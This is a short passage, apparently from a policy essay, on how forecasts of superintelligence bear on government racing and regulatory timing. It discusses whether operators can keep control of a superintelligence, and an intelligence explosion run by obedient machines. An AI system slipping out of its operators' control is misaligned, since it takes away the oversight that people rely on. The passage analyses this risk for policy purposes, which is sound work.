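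The first two camps make almost the same forecast but give opposite advice. If the winner can control a superintelligence, a government has a reason to race for it. If nobody can, winning the race is no better than losing it. According to Amadori and colleagues, the two camps disagree over the assumption that the operators will keep control. A government that hears only that superintelligence is coming may start racing without examining that assumption.

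Regulators could make a related mistake in choosing when to step in. If they waited for an AI that improved itself without human help, they would miss a dangerous system that people had built by ordinary research. If they used Jackson's test, they would wait for an AI that set its own goals, and an explosion carried out by obedient machines could be nearly over before they noticed it.
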